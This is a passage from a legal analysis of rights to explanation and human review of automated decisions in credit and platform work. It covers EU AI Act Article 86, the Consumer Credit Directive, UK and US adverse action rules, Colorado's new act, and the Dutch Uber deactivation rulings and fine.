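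The bank owes her a clear and meaningful explanation of "the role of the AI system" in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision". For the role, the manual suggests that the bank describe what the system did, whether its contribution was low, medium or high, and whether an employee could correct the result and did so. For the main elements, it lists the applicant's data, the criteria and their weights, roughly how the system works, and the consequences for her. A bank that followed this advice would write a good letter, but the advice is not binding, and the article defines neither phrase. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, point out that the Act does not require the Commission to issue guidance on Article 86, and they expect courts and authorities to take several years to fill the gap.

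Article 86 does not give her the right to have a person look at her file again or listen to her objections. If she thinks someone has broken the Act, she can complain to a market surveillance authority, one of the national bodies that supervise AI systems. The article sets no deadline for the bank's reply, so the manual uses the GDPR's one-month limit. The Act sets no specific fine for ignoring a request, although member states may create penalties. According to Dirutigliano and Baldini, a missing explanation does not in itself make a private company's decision unlawful.

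### When the right gives way

Article 86(2) allows other laws to restrict the right, for example to protect trade secrets, though according to the manual a company may not then refuse all information. Under Article 86(3), the right applies "only to the extent that" other EU law does not already provide it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the Court of Justice found a right to explanation in the GDPR, which may limit when Article 86 of the AI Act applies. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, concludes in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. Dirutigliano and Baldini think the two rights should complement each other, but worry that the ruling leaves Article 86 with little use beyond decisions with meaningful human involvement. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two provisions, also finds that Article 86 adds protection.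 For credit scoring, Górski argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (2026) that the Consumer Credit Directive takes precedence over Article 86.

The words "to the extent" suggest an answer between these positions. If another law already entitles the applicant to the reasons for her score, she does not need Article 86 to get them, but she may still need it to learn how the score influenced an employee who made the decision. The manual sensibly advises companies to check both rights and send one answer until a court settles the point.

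### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The general starting date of the AI Act was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the main duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The amendment neither changes nor postpones Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

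Someone who asks a bank for an explanation today will probably still not get one. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk has been postponed, so the bank can argue that none of these systems is legally high-risk yet. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

She will find the transitional rule in Article 111(2) harder to answer. If a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the postponed date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Every system that a bank uses in December 2026 will have been in service before that date. The rule makes an exception for prohibited practices, and legislators could have added another for Article 86 if they had wanted it to cover existing systems. The wording therefore favours the bank. A court might still read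 the rule more narrowly, because Recital 39 presents it mainly as a way to give providers time and spare them new certification, which has little to do with answering a customer's letter.

On this reading, the exemption will not end in December 2027 either, and a bank that keeps its old scoring system without significant changes could remain outside Article 86 indefinitely. Systems for public authorities, by contrast, must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption should cover fewer systems over time as lenders and bureaus replace theirs, as SCHUFA did this year, but they decide when to do so.

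The postponement also delays Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. This duty starts in December 2027. Until then, someone may have a right under Article 86 but not know that a system was used, because the Act will not yet require the deployer to tell them.

### Files that the applicant never sees

Much of the AI Act concerns documents, but the most detailed ones do not go to the people affected. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) summarises the duties. The provider must prepare a technical file on the system's design, logic, parameters and performance, which authorities can inspect. It must also give deployers instructions for use that cover the system's purpose and limits, how to interpret its outputs and how humans should oversee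 it. A credit applicant gets only the deployer's explanation under Article 86.

The technical file could help her indirectly. If she complains, a market surveillance authority could compare the bank's letter with the file, and Górski notes that such authorities may even obtain source code. Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can request the documentation through the market surveillance authority. Unlike most letters to consumers, the file is static documentation that someone other than its writer can check. However, a provider writes it before the system decides about anyone, so an authority could learn from it that the system uses postcodes, but not that her application was refused because of her postcode.

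The bank has a problem too, because it must explain a system that another company may have built. Simona Demková, a lawyer at Leiden University, criticises Article 86 for this in *The AI Act’s Right to Explanation*, published by MediaLaws. She gives the example of an officer who refuses someone a travel authorisation after a search in ETIAS, the EU's system for screening travellers. The officer could answer that the search led to the refusal and that someone verified the output manually. Demková thinks this answer would most likely satisfy the article, but that the traveller would be no better informed and the officer alone could never tell whether the output came from discriminatory profiling.

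Demková therefore proposes an "integrated" right. Deployers would have to get enough information from the provider and be able to ask it whether the system may have produced an unlawful result. Where the deployer is a public authority, she would also read Article 86 together with the authority's existing duty to give reasons. The explanation would then have to be enough for people to judge their chances on appeal and for a court to review the decision.

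The part of the proposal about public authorities is well founded, since they must give reasons whether or not they use AI. The part about banks has less support in the text, because Article 86 does not mention the provider. Dirutigliano and Baldini expect that deployers will have to obtain the information by contract, often with little bargaining power. A large bank can insist on such a clause when it buys a system, but a small lender may have to accept the supplier's terms.

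### Which explanations would be good enough

A bank could avoid some of this difficulty by using a model simple enough for people to read directly. On one disputed reading, Article 86 requires such interpretable models, since a deployer that cannot understand its system cannot explain it clearly. Dirutigliano and Baldini come close to this view for public authorities, whose systems they think will probably need some inherent explainability. But they also warn that general pressure to use interpretable models could keep developers from deploying the best systems. Article 86 regulates the explanation rather than the type of model, so at most it indirectly excludes complex models when nobody can give a clear and meaningful account of what they did.

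Giving the explanation Article 86 requires is partly a technical problem. Sovrano and colleagues compared ten methods for explaining models from the outside to find which suit Article 86 best, grading each from 1 to 5 on several properties. On their reading of the law, an explanation must name only inputs that influenced the result, omit none that did, stay stable when the case changes slightly, and be short. They also counted resistance to deliberate manipulation, at half weight.

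SHAP, a feature attribution method, came first. Sovrano and colleagues averaged its grades within three groups and divided them by five:

- faithfulness: grades 5 and 5, so 1.0;
- robustness: grades 4 and 4, so 0.8;
- brevity: grade 3, so 0.6.

The overall score is the mean of the three, (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, came second with 0.68. By the same formula, DiCE, which generates counterfactual explanations, gets about 0.67, but its stability grade is only 1, and it can give different answers each time it runs. An applicant who asked twice might be told first that she needed less debt and then that she needed a longer credit history.

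These scores are a rough guide. ChatGPT drafted the grades, and the researchers revised all of them using the literature. They did not test the methods on real decisions. Moderate changes in the legal weights left the ranking intact, but the researchers did not check how errors in the grades would affect it. They state that a high score does not prove compliance. They also excluded models that people can read directly, so the result gives a bank no reason to prefer a complex model with SHAP to a simple one without it.

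### A review under the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18(8) of Directive (EU) 2023/2225, the revised Consumer Credit Directive, has applied since 20 November 2026. The directive binds member states, so a borrower relies on the national law that implements it. It covers most consumer loans but excludes mortgages and, with few exceptions, loans above €100,000.

The article applies where the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. As Górski observes, this is a much lower bar than the GDPR's. The consumer can then demand human intervention from the lender, which consists of three rights:

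- to obtain a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- to express her own point of view;
- to request a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan.

The lender must tell her about these rights. When it rejects an application, it must also tell her if it used automated processing and how she can contest the result.

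This wording avoids the problem Sarra found in the GDPR, where an applicant who asks for human intervention may lose her right to contest the decision by doing so. Under the directive, she keeps the right to a review no matter how many employees look at the file, because automated processing was still involved. However, the lender itself does the review, and the applicant still has no right to the loan.

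The directive is less clear about what the explanation must contain. Górski points out that "logic" could mean anything from a remark that the bank used AI to a complete set of formulas. He wants the bank to also justify its decision by giving the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and an argument that connects them. He argues that a bank should not be able to justify a decision just by pointing to a score, in the same way that a court relying on an expert cannot just state that the expert decided.

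Comparing banks to courts is attractive, especially since a consumer who requests a review needs reasons to argue against, but the two have different duties. Dirutigliano and Baldini note that a public authority must show a legal basis for its decision, whereas a private lender may refuse anyone as long as it breaks no law. Górski also goes too far in treating formulas and weights as useless to consumers, since those who cannot read them could have an expert check them.

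### The United Kingdom's rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A controller may now generally leave significant decisions to software without a contract, a statute or the person's consent, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The controller must always give the person information about the decision, let her make representations, provide human intervention if she wants it, and let her contest the result. These safeguards cover more cases than those in the EU's Article 22(3) because they do not depend on a contract or consent.

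The British rules still apply only to decisions without meaningful human involvement, and the government can define by regulation what counts as meaningful. "Information about the decision" may also amount to less than an explanation. The British version of Article 15 still lets people ask for the logic involved, but the Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not bind British courts.

| Law | Applies to | Notice | Explanation | Own view | Human intervention | Review |
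|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Solely automated decisions | Yes | Yes | Contract or consent cases | Contract or consent cases | Contract or consent cases |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on Annex III systems | From December 2027 | Yes, but older systems probably exempt | No | No | No |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments involving automated processing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
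| UK rules of 2025 | Solely automated decisions | Yes | Information about the decision; logic on request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The directive is the most generous of the four but covers the narrowest subject. A separate EU law on platform work similarly combines explanation and human review for people who work through apps.

### One refused loan under three laws

Suppose a woman in Austria asks a bank for an €8,000 loan in December 2026. The bank's AI system gives her a poor score because of a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. An employee with the power to approve the loan reads the score and her payslips, and refuses it.

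Under the directive, she does not have to prove how much the employee relied on the score. She asks for an explanation, sees the debt listed there, tells the bank that it is not hers and requests a review. The bank must then reconsider both the assessment and the refusal. If it carelessly confirms them, she will have to take her evidence to someone outside the bank.

Under Article 86 the bank can probably reply that its system is exempt. If the bank had introduced a new system in 2028, she could have asked what role the system played, and might have learned that the employee had followed its recommendation without checking the debt. That would help her argue against the decision, but Article 86 would not oblige the bank to discuss it with her.

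If she lived in Leeds, her rights would depend on whether the employee really weighed her case. If he did, the new British safeguards would not apply, and she would have to rely on her general rights to see her data and have errors corrected. If he merely passed on the score, or if nobody looked at all, the bank would have to hear her objection and let her contest the refusal. She would first have to find out from the bank which of these had happened, because only the bank would know.

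## Written reasons for credit denials in the United States

Since the 1970s, decades before the debate over a right to explanation in the GDPR, American lenders have had to give applicants reasons for refusing them credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, imposes this duty whether an employee or software made the decision. Unlike the SCHUFA claimants, an American applicant therefore does not have to prove that the lender relied on a score. But she receives only a short letter, and the lender does not have to discuss it with her or reconsider the refusal.

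### What the letter must contain

Lawyers call the letter an adverse action notice. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender to notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either give specific reasons or state that she can ask for them within 60 days. If she asks, the lender has 30 days to answer.

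The reasons a lender gives for denying credit must be the principal ones. It may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, and it does not allow the lender to leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the letter must mention the car. When software and an employee both take part in the decision, the reasons must come from the stage at which the applicant failed. An applicant who passed the scoring stage but was denied because an employee disliked her record must get the employee's reasons.

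However, the lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. If it writes only "length of residence", she can guess that she has not lived at her address for long enough. She would find it much harder to guess how "type of occupation", which appears in one of the official sample letters, counted against her.

The best-known sample form, in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, is a checklist of 23 reasons and a line for "other". The reasons include "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", "limited credit experience" and "bankruptcy". If the real reason is not listed, the lender must write it in rather than tick the closest match. A lender that looks only at bank references, for instance, must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

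Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but its commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It gives no evidence for that number. A short list is still sensible, because a lender could otherwise hide the debt that led to the denial among fifteen factors that each lowered the score by a point or two. The drawback is that the lender has to choose which reasons to include.

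### From points to reasons

Many lenders use a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and adds them up. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a denial. The lender can report the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for that factor, using the average either among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants.

In this invented example, the lender approves anyone with at least 200 points, and the applicant has 160.

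| Factor | Her points | Average, people who just passed | Her shortfall | Average, all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 45 | 50 | 5 | 70 | **25** |
| Debt relative to income | 30 | 48 | **18** | 50 | **20** |
| Length of credit history | 20 | 35 | **15** | 38 | 18 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 25 | 35 | 10 | 36 | 11 |
| Length of employment | 40 | 34 | none | 42 | 2 |
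| Total | 160 | 202 | | 236 | |

If the letter has room for two reasons, the first method gives "debt relative to income" and "length of credit history", while the second gives "payment record" and "debt relative to income". Her payment record is poor, but applicants who barely pass tend to have poor records too, so it stands out only when she is compared with the whole pool of applicants, as in the second method.

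Both letters would be accurate, but she might respond to them differently. Suppose her record is poor because a store wrongly reported that she missed a payment. The second letter would prompt her to look for the error, while the first would not mention her payments. If each letter gave four reasons, both would name the same four factors in a different order, so the choice of method matters more when the list is very short. Regulation B does not require the lender to tell her which method it used.

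Both letters rank her weaknesses, but unlike a counterfactual explanation, neither tells her what would be enough to get the loan. If she raised both factors in the first letter to the average for applicants who just passed, she would gain 33 points and be denied again with a score of 193.

The points on a scorecard are at least exact. With a more complex model, in which one factor's effect depends on others, the lender first has to estimate each factor's contribution with a feature attribution method, and the estimate may be wrong.

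### The right to see and dispute the file

A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers the data behind the decision. It lets people check what credit bureaus, which American law calls consumer reporting agencies, hold about them. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the ECOA notice is instead meant to make lending decisions more transparent.

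If a lender used a credit report, its letter must name the agency that supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to ask that agency for a free copy, and she can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete. If the lender used a credit score from the agency, the letter must also state the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. These factors do not replace the lender's own reasons for the refusal, so one letter can contain two lists, and applicants may well confuse them.

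The sample letters state that the agency "played no part in our decision" and cannot explain it. SCHUFA gave German applicants much the same answer, but they were worse off because the bank could not explain the score either. In the United States, the lender must give its reasons and the agency must disclose the applicant's file.

Once a consumer disputes an entry in her credit report, the credit reporting agency normally has 30 days to investigate. It must pass the dispute to the company that supplied the information, which must also investigate. If nobody can verify the entry, the agency must correct or delete it. If the agency keeps the entry, she can add a short statement to her file or go to court.

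This is a limited form of contestation. She can argue that a debt is not hers, but not that the lender gave too much weight to debts. She also argues with the agency rather than the lender. If the agency corrects her report, she can ask it to send the new version to lenders that recently received the old one. But neither federal law requires the lender to reopen her application, so she usually has to apply again.

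### How many reports contain errors

The best evidence on disputes comes from a study that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, reported to Congress in December 2012. The FTC's researchers recruited 1,001 people chosen to resemble the population with credit records and obtained 2,968 reports on them from the three national credit reporting agencies. A trained assistant reviewed the reports with each participant. Participants who found errors that could affect their credit scores disputed the errors through the normal procedure, and the scoring company FICO then recalculated the scores.

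| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a potentially material error in at least one report | 262 | 26% |
| Had at least one report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved to a better credit risk tier | 52 | 5% |

About four in five of the people who identified such an error therefore saw some change, and one in five moved to a tier in which lenders might offer them a lower interest rate. The procedure made no difference for most participants, but 5% of Americans with credit records is several million people.

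A changed report does not prove that the original entry was false, because an agency may delete an entry when the company that supplied it fails to reply. The study may also overstate how well the procedure works for people without help, because experts helped every participant read the reports and spot errors. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC returned to 121 participants whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. It found that 84 still believed some of the information was wrong, and half of those 84 planned to give up their disputes.

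Newer figures are higher but less reliable than the FTC's, which are now 14 years old. In a 2024 project by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, 44% of the volunteers who checked their credit reports found at least one error, and 27% found one that the organisation considered serious. People who suspect a mistake are more likely to volunteer, and Consumer Reports, unlike the FTC, did not follow each alleged error through a dispute and a new score.

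The FTC's participants found errors by reading their credit reports, without needing a refusal letter. The letter alone would rarely have been enough, because only the report lists individual debts. An applicant with debts of her own might accept "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" without question, even if the delinquent debt is someone else's. She would have to read the report to find the error and dispute it to have the debt removed.

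The letter also tells the applicant which agency to approach, at the time when she has most reason to check her data. If the data are correct, she learns roughly what to improve before she applies again. If she suspects discrimination, she can test the written reasons against the treatment of other applicants. The duty to give accurate reasons also affects lenders before they write to anyone, because they must be able to find out what those reasons are.

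### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

By 2022, lenders had begun to use models whose results they could not easily trace to particular inputs. In a circular that May, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender may not use such a model if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for denying credit. It added that the complexity of the technology is no defence.

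A second circular, in September 2023, covered lenders that use unusual data, such as what people buy, but tick the standard reasons on the sample form. If a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is probably not an adequate reason, even if the lender considers her profession a clue to her future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would also have to write more than "purchasing history".

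On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The underlying duty did not change, because the circulars only interpreted it. The Federal Reserve Board (2011), which used to administer Regulation B, traced the duty to section 701(d) of the ECOA, a statute the CFPB cannot repeal. Under that section, a lender must give the reasons or tell the applicant of her right to them. Applicants can also enforce the Act themselves. In an appeals court opinion on a couple's suit for damages against Pico Credit, Judge Tate read section 701(d) as requiring a written statement of specific reasons.

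Much of what the circulars added also appears elsewhere. The commentary still forbids lenders to omit a principal reason, and the instructions for the sample forms still forbid them to tick the closest box. Losing the circulars matters more for how detailed a reason must be. A lender can now cite the passage that excuses it from explaining how or why a factor counted, and argue that "purchasing history" is specific enough. The 2023 circular rejected that argument. Without the circular, a court would have to decide what "specific" means for data that nobody had in mind when the government drew up the form.

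The CFPB's next major proposal for Regulation B, in November 2025, would not change the content of the notices, but it could make them less useful. It would end ECOA claims against lending rules that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group. A woman who learns from her letter that her occupation counted against her might suspect that this factor mainly harms women, but under the proposal she could not bring a federal ECOA claim based on that effect alone.

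### What Colorado adds

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will give refused applicants a chance to have a person reconsider the decision, which the federal laws do not. The state's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed in May 2026, replaces an earlier AI law that never took effect. It covers credit, jobs, housing, insurance, education, health care and public benefits, with exemptions for many insurers and health-care organisations. It applies when software "materially influences" a decision, even one made by a human.

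After an adverse decision, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the role of the software in plain language. It must also explain how the person can get more information, including the software's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data. The person may then ask for instructions on correcting false data and for a human review.

The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and training for the task, must consider the relevant primary evidence available, and may not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the main factors behind that output. If an applicant shows that a debt is not hers, such a reviewer could approve the loan, while an agency that corrects her credit file cannot.

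But the organisation has to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the act does not define those words. A lender might argue that reviewing every refused $500 loan would cost more than the loans are worth. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive has no such condition. Colorado's right of correction also does not cover predictions or scores. An applicant can have a wrong debt removed, but she needs the review to get a decision based on the corrected data. California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day, but apply only where software decides without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes that they require businesses to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal, with some exceptions.

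The explanation may be less of an advance for borrowers. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require specific and accurate reasons, and the person's score if it was a principal reason. An organisation that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would break the law, a position close to that of the withdrawn 2022 circular. But lenders that send a federal notice would only have to add how to get more information and how to use the new rights. Someone whose bank sends her debt to a collection agency without a federal notice could therefore receive a fuller explanation than someone whose bank refuses her a loan. The American Financial Services Association (2026), which represents lenders, welcomed the draft's clear standards for combining the two notices.

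The department revised the draft in October. The new version presumes that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed an output about the person and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful employee may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the organisation can rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review, and it is the only party likely to have that evidence. Germany's Federal Court of Justice used similar reasoning to help the SCHUFA claimants.

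Crenshaw also opposes giving people their scores on request because the scores could help someone reverse-engineer the model. But one person's score reveals very little about a model, and federal law already requires lenders to disclose the agency scores they use. The concern is more convincing for fraud scores, which criminals could collect by submitting many test applications.

Unlike the two federal laws, the new act does not let applicants sue an organisation that ignores them. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 he must usually give the organisation 60 days to correct a violation before he acts. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general's office has indicated that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapt. For the budget year in which the act takes effect, the legislature gave the department $46,190 to implement it and assumed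 that the work would require 0.4 of a full-time post.

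## Uber's deactivated drivers and the right to a human contact person

A driver who works through an app may learn that he has been deactivated only when he can no longer log in, and his income from the app stops at that moment. This happened to Uber drivers in several European countries between 2018 and 2022, after software flagged them for suspected fraud or passengers gave them low ratings. Their complaints led to a series of Dutch court rulings and one of the largest fines under the GDPR. The EU has since adopted a directive that requires platforms to give the people who work through them a human contact person they can talk to.

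### What Uber told the drivers

*Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally* (Mostowy, 2020) describes a man who had driven for Uber for two years, with high ratings, when its software flagged his account and the company dropped him. Uber accused him of "fraudulent activities" and gave no further explanation. He asked for more information and a face-to-face meeting, but got neither. He then had to defend his driver's licence before the city authorities and find another job.

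He sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. The main case about deactivated accounts concerned four drivers. According to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber had told each of them in a message that it had closed the account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

Uber told the court that people had made these decisions. Its software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and two members of a risk team then investigated each case it flagged. Internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's output. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, adds that both employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. If Uber's description was accurate, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions did not apply.

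### Rulings that left the review untested

The Amsterdam District Court decided three cases in March 2021, two against Uber and one against Ola, a rival ride-hailing company. In the deactivation case, it accepted Uber's description of the risk team. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the drivers had not contested this description, and Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven. The drivers therefore had no right to learn the logic of the fraud software. Under the ordinary right of access, however, Uber had to disclose the data about the alleged fraud on which it had based the deactivations, according to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

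In the other two cases, drivers wanted data that would help them prove they were employees. The court found that they had not shown that the automatic matching of drivers and passengers affected them significantly. It took a different view of Ola's software, which deducted money from drivers' pay without human involvement when it classified a ride as invalid. The court ordered Ola to tell the drivers the main criteria and their role in the deductions, so that the drivers could check whether the deductions were correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a court in Europe had recognised a right to an explanation under the GDPR.

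The organisations backing the drivers objected that drivers had to prove a decision was automated before they could demand information about it, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*. The SCHUFA claimants in Germany later faced the same difficulty, and in both cases the company held the evidence.

Two weeks before the March rulings, the same court had ordered Uber to restore the accounts of another group of drivers within a week. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court found Uber had dismissed them by software alone. But this was a default judgment, because Uber had not appeared. In April the company told ITV News that it had only just learned of the case (*Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud*, 2021). The court had thus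 treated Uber's deactivations first as automated decisions and then as human ones, each time because one side had not challenged the other's account, and nobody had yet examined what the risk team did.

### What the appeal court wanted to see

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined Uber's review in April 2023. By then the drivers disputed that the review was real, and Uber had to support its description with evidence. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* quotes the court's conclusion that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not made clear the qualifications of the employees, who worked in an office in Kraków. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also found no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a blocked driver and based its decision on the conversation.

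The court therefore held that Uber had dismissed three of the four drivers by automated means alone, in breach of Article 22. Uber said, and nobody disputed, that it had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account. The court found it plausible that a person had made that decision, so it ruled against the driver.

The court used the interview as evidence of human involvement, which is sensible as long as an interview is not treated as the definition of it. A reviewer could reach a sound decision by studying a driver's trip records carefully without calling him, or could call him as a formality after making up her mind. Still, a conversation is the most obvious way to learn things that are not in the records, such as that the police had closed a road, and a company that holds such conversations should be able to produce examples.

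Because a human had taken part in the decision, the ruling left the driver whom Uber had interviewed with no claim to an explanation of the software under the GDPR and no right to contest the decision under Article 22. Sarra had earlier described this problem as a puzzle about the wording of the regulation.

The court went further than the lower court on other decisions. It found that Uber's pricing system affected drivers considerably, since Uber applied it to every passenger and each price helped determine the driver's income. A single price has a small effect, but a driver who gets 50 cents less on each of 20 rides a day loses €2,500 over 250 working days. Uber had to explain how it used drivers' data to set prices and allocate rides, and Ola had to explain its earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores".

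In his annotation *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), Metikoš (2023) sets out what these explanations had to contain. The companies had to disclose the factors they considered and the weight of each at an aggregated level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. The court rejected the companies' trade secrecy defence because they had refused to give any information when they could have given some. Metikoš welcomes this but criticises the court for limiting the right to explanation to fully automated decisions. He prefers the position of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 had granted an explanation where a human was involved. Under that reading, the interviewed driver would also have had a claim.

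The court gave the companies two months to comply, with daily penalties for delay, as Lomas (2023) reported in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*. In October a court found that Uber had not complied and owed €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had deactivated the drivers between 2018 and 2020, roughly three to five years before this ruling.

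### The fine of 2026

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The case went to the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

In its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the Dutch authority found that Uber had answered drivers' requests for data in a form that was hard to use and had provided the accompanying guidance only in English. A French driver could therefore receive his data without being able to understand what Uber had recorded about him. The authority fined Uber €10 million.

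In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the automated deactivations themselves, in a case covering events from 2018 to 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), a summary by the French authority CNIL, lists temporary deactivation for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent deactivation for low customer ratings. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had breached the prohibition in Article 22 and, under Article 13, had told drivers too little about the automation. Uber has since ended the violations.

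According to the authority, no human had looked at these cases. They are therefore easier than the Amsterdam cases, where the court had to decide whether two employees' involvement was meaningful, and the fine gives little guidance on how good a review must be. It does show that a temporary block can be serious enough for Article 22 to apply. Uber replies that such suspensions were usually brief, but even a week without income may be hard on a driver who makes weekly payments on his car.

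Uber has appealed. In Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company calls the fine disproportionate, denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, and says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes drivers whom the software suspended for suspected fraud. Uber has a stronger argument about the size of the fine, which depends heavily on the size of the company. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) calculates the fine at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, below the legal maximum of 4%.

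Outsiders cannot easily judge whether software alone ever permanently removed a low-rated driver. Neither side had published the full decision when The Next Web reported on the case in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The drivers get no money from the fine, but a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them obtain their data is preparing a separate claim for compensation.

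### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, deals with this kind of dispute directly. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, whether as employees or as self-employed. Its rules on explanation apply to significant decisions that software takes or merely supports, so a platform cannot avoid them by adding a reviewer. Articles 10 and 11 set out a sequence:

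1. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account.
2. For such a decision, and for others such as a refusal to pay for completed work, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.
3. The person can ask for an explanation, spoken or written, and must have access to a contact person with whom to discuss and clarify the facts, circumstances and reasons.
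4. The person, or a representative, can request a review. The platform has two weeks to send a precise and reasoned written reply.
5. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must rectify it within two weeks of having made it, or offer adequate compensation if it cannot. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the software or no longer using it.

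Suppose software flags a driver in Brussels because he took a long route to the airport on three trips, and an employee suspends him on a Monday. He must receive written reasons that day. On Tuesday he tells the contact person that the police had closed a tunnel. If she can see his trips and confirm the closure, he may be back at work by the evening. If she can't help, he requests a review that day, and the reply is due two weeks later. If he earns €120 a day and works six days a week, he will have lost €1,560 by then.

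The example also shows two defects in the drafting. The deadline for rectifying runs from the original decision, so it expires on the Monday before the reply is due. Once the platform restores the account, it may also argue that it has rectified the decision and owes nothing for the lost days. National legislators could fix both problems by clarifying that a driver can recover his lost income even if he gets his account back.

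If an employee must approve every suspension, the platform needs staff at all hours, and its software can't immediately block someone driving with a stolen account, as a passenger would probably want. But an employee can approve an urgent block in a minute and examine the case properly afterwards, and the written reasons and the review will show whether anyone did.

Article 11 excludes people who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation on platforms and traders, which has its own rules on reasons and complaints. Some self-employed people who sell services to consumers through an app may fall into that group. Uber drivers may not be excluded, because the Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber provided a transport service and was more than an intermediary. Even if they are, Article 10's ban on automated suspensions still protects them.

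#### Where the directive applies

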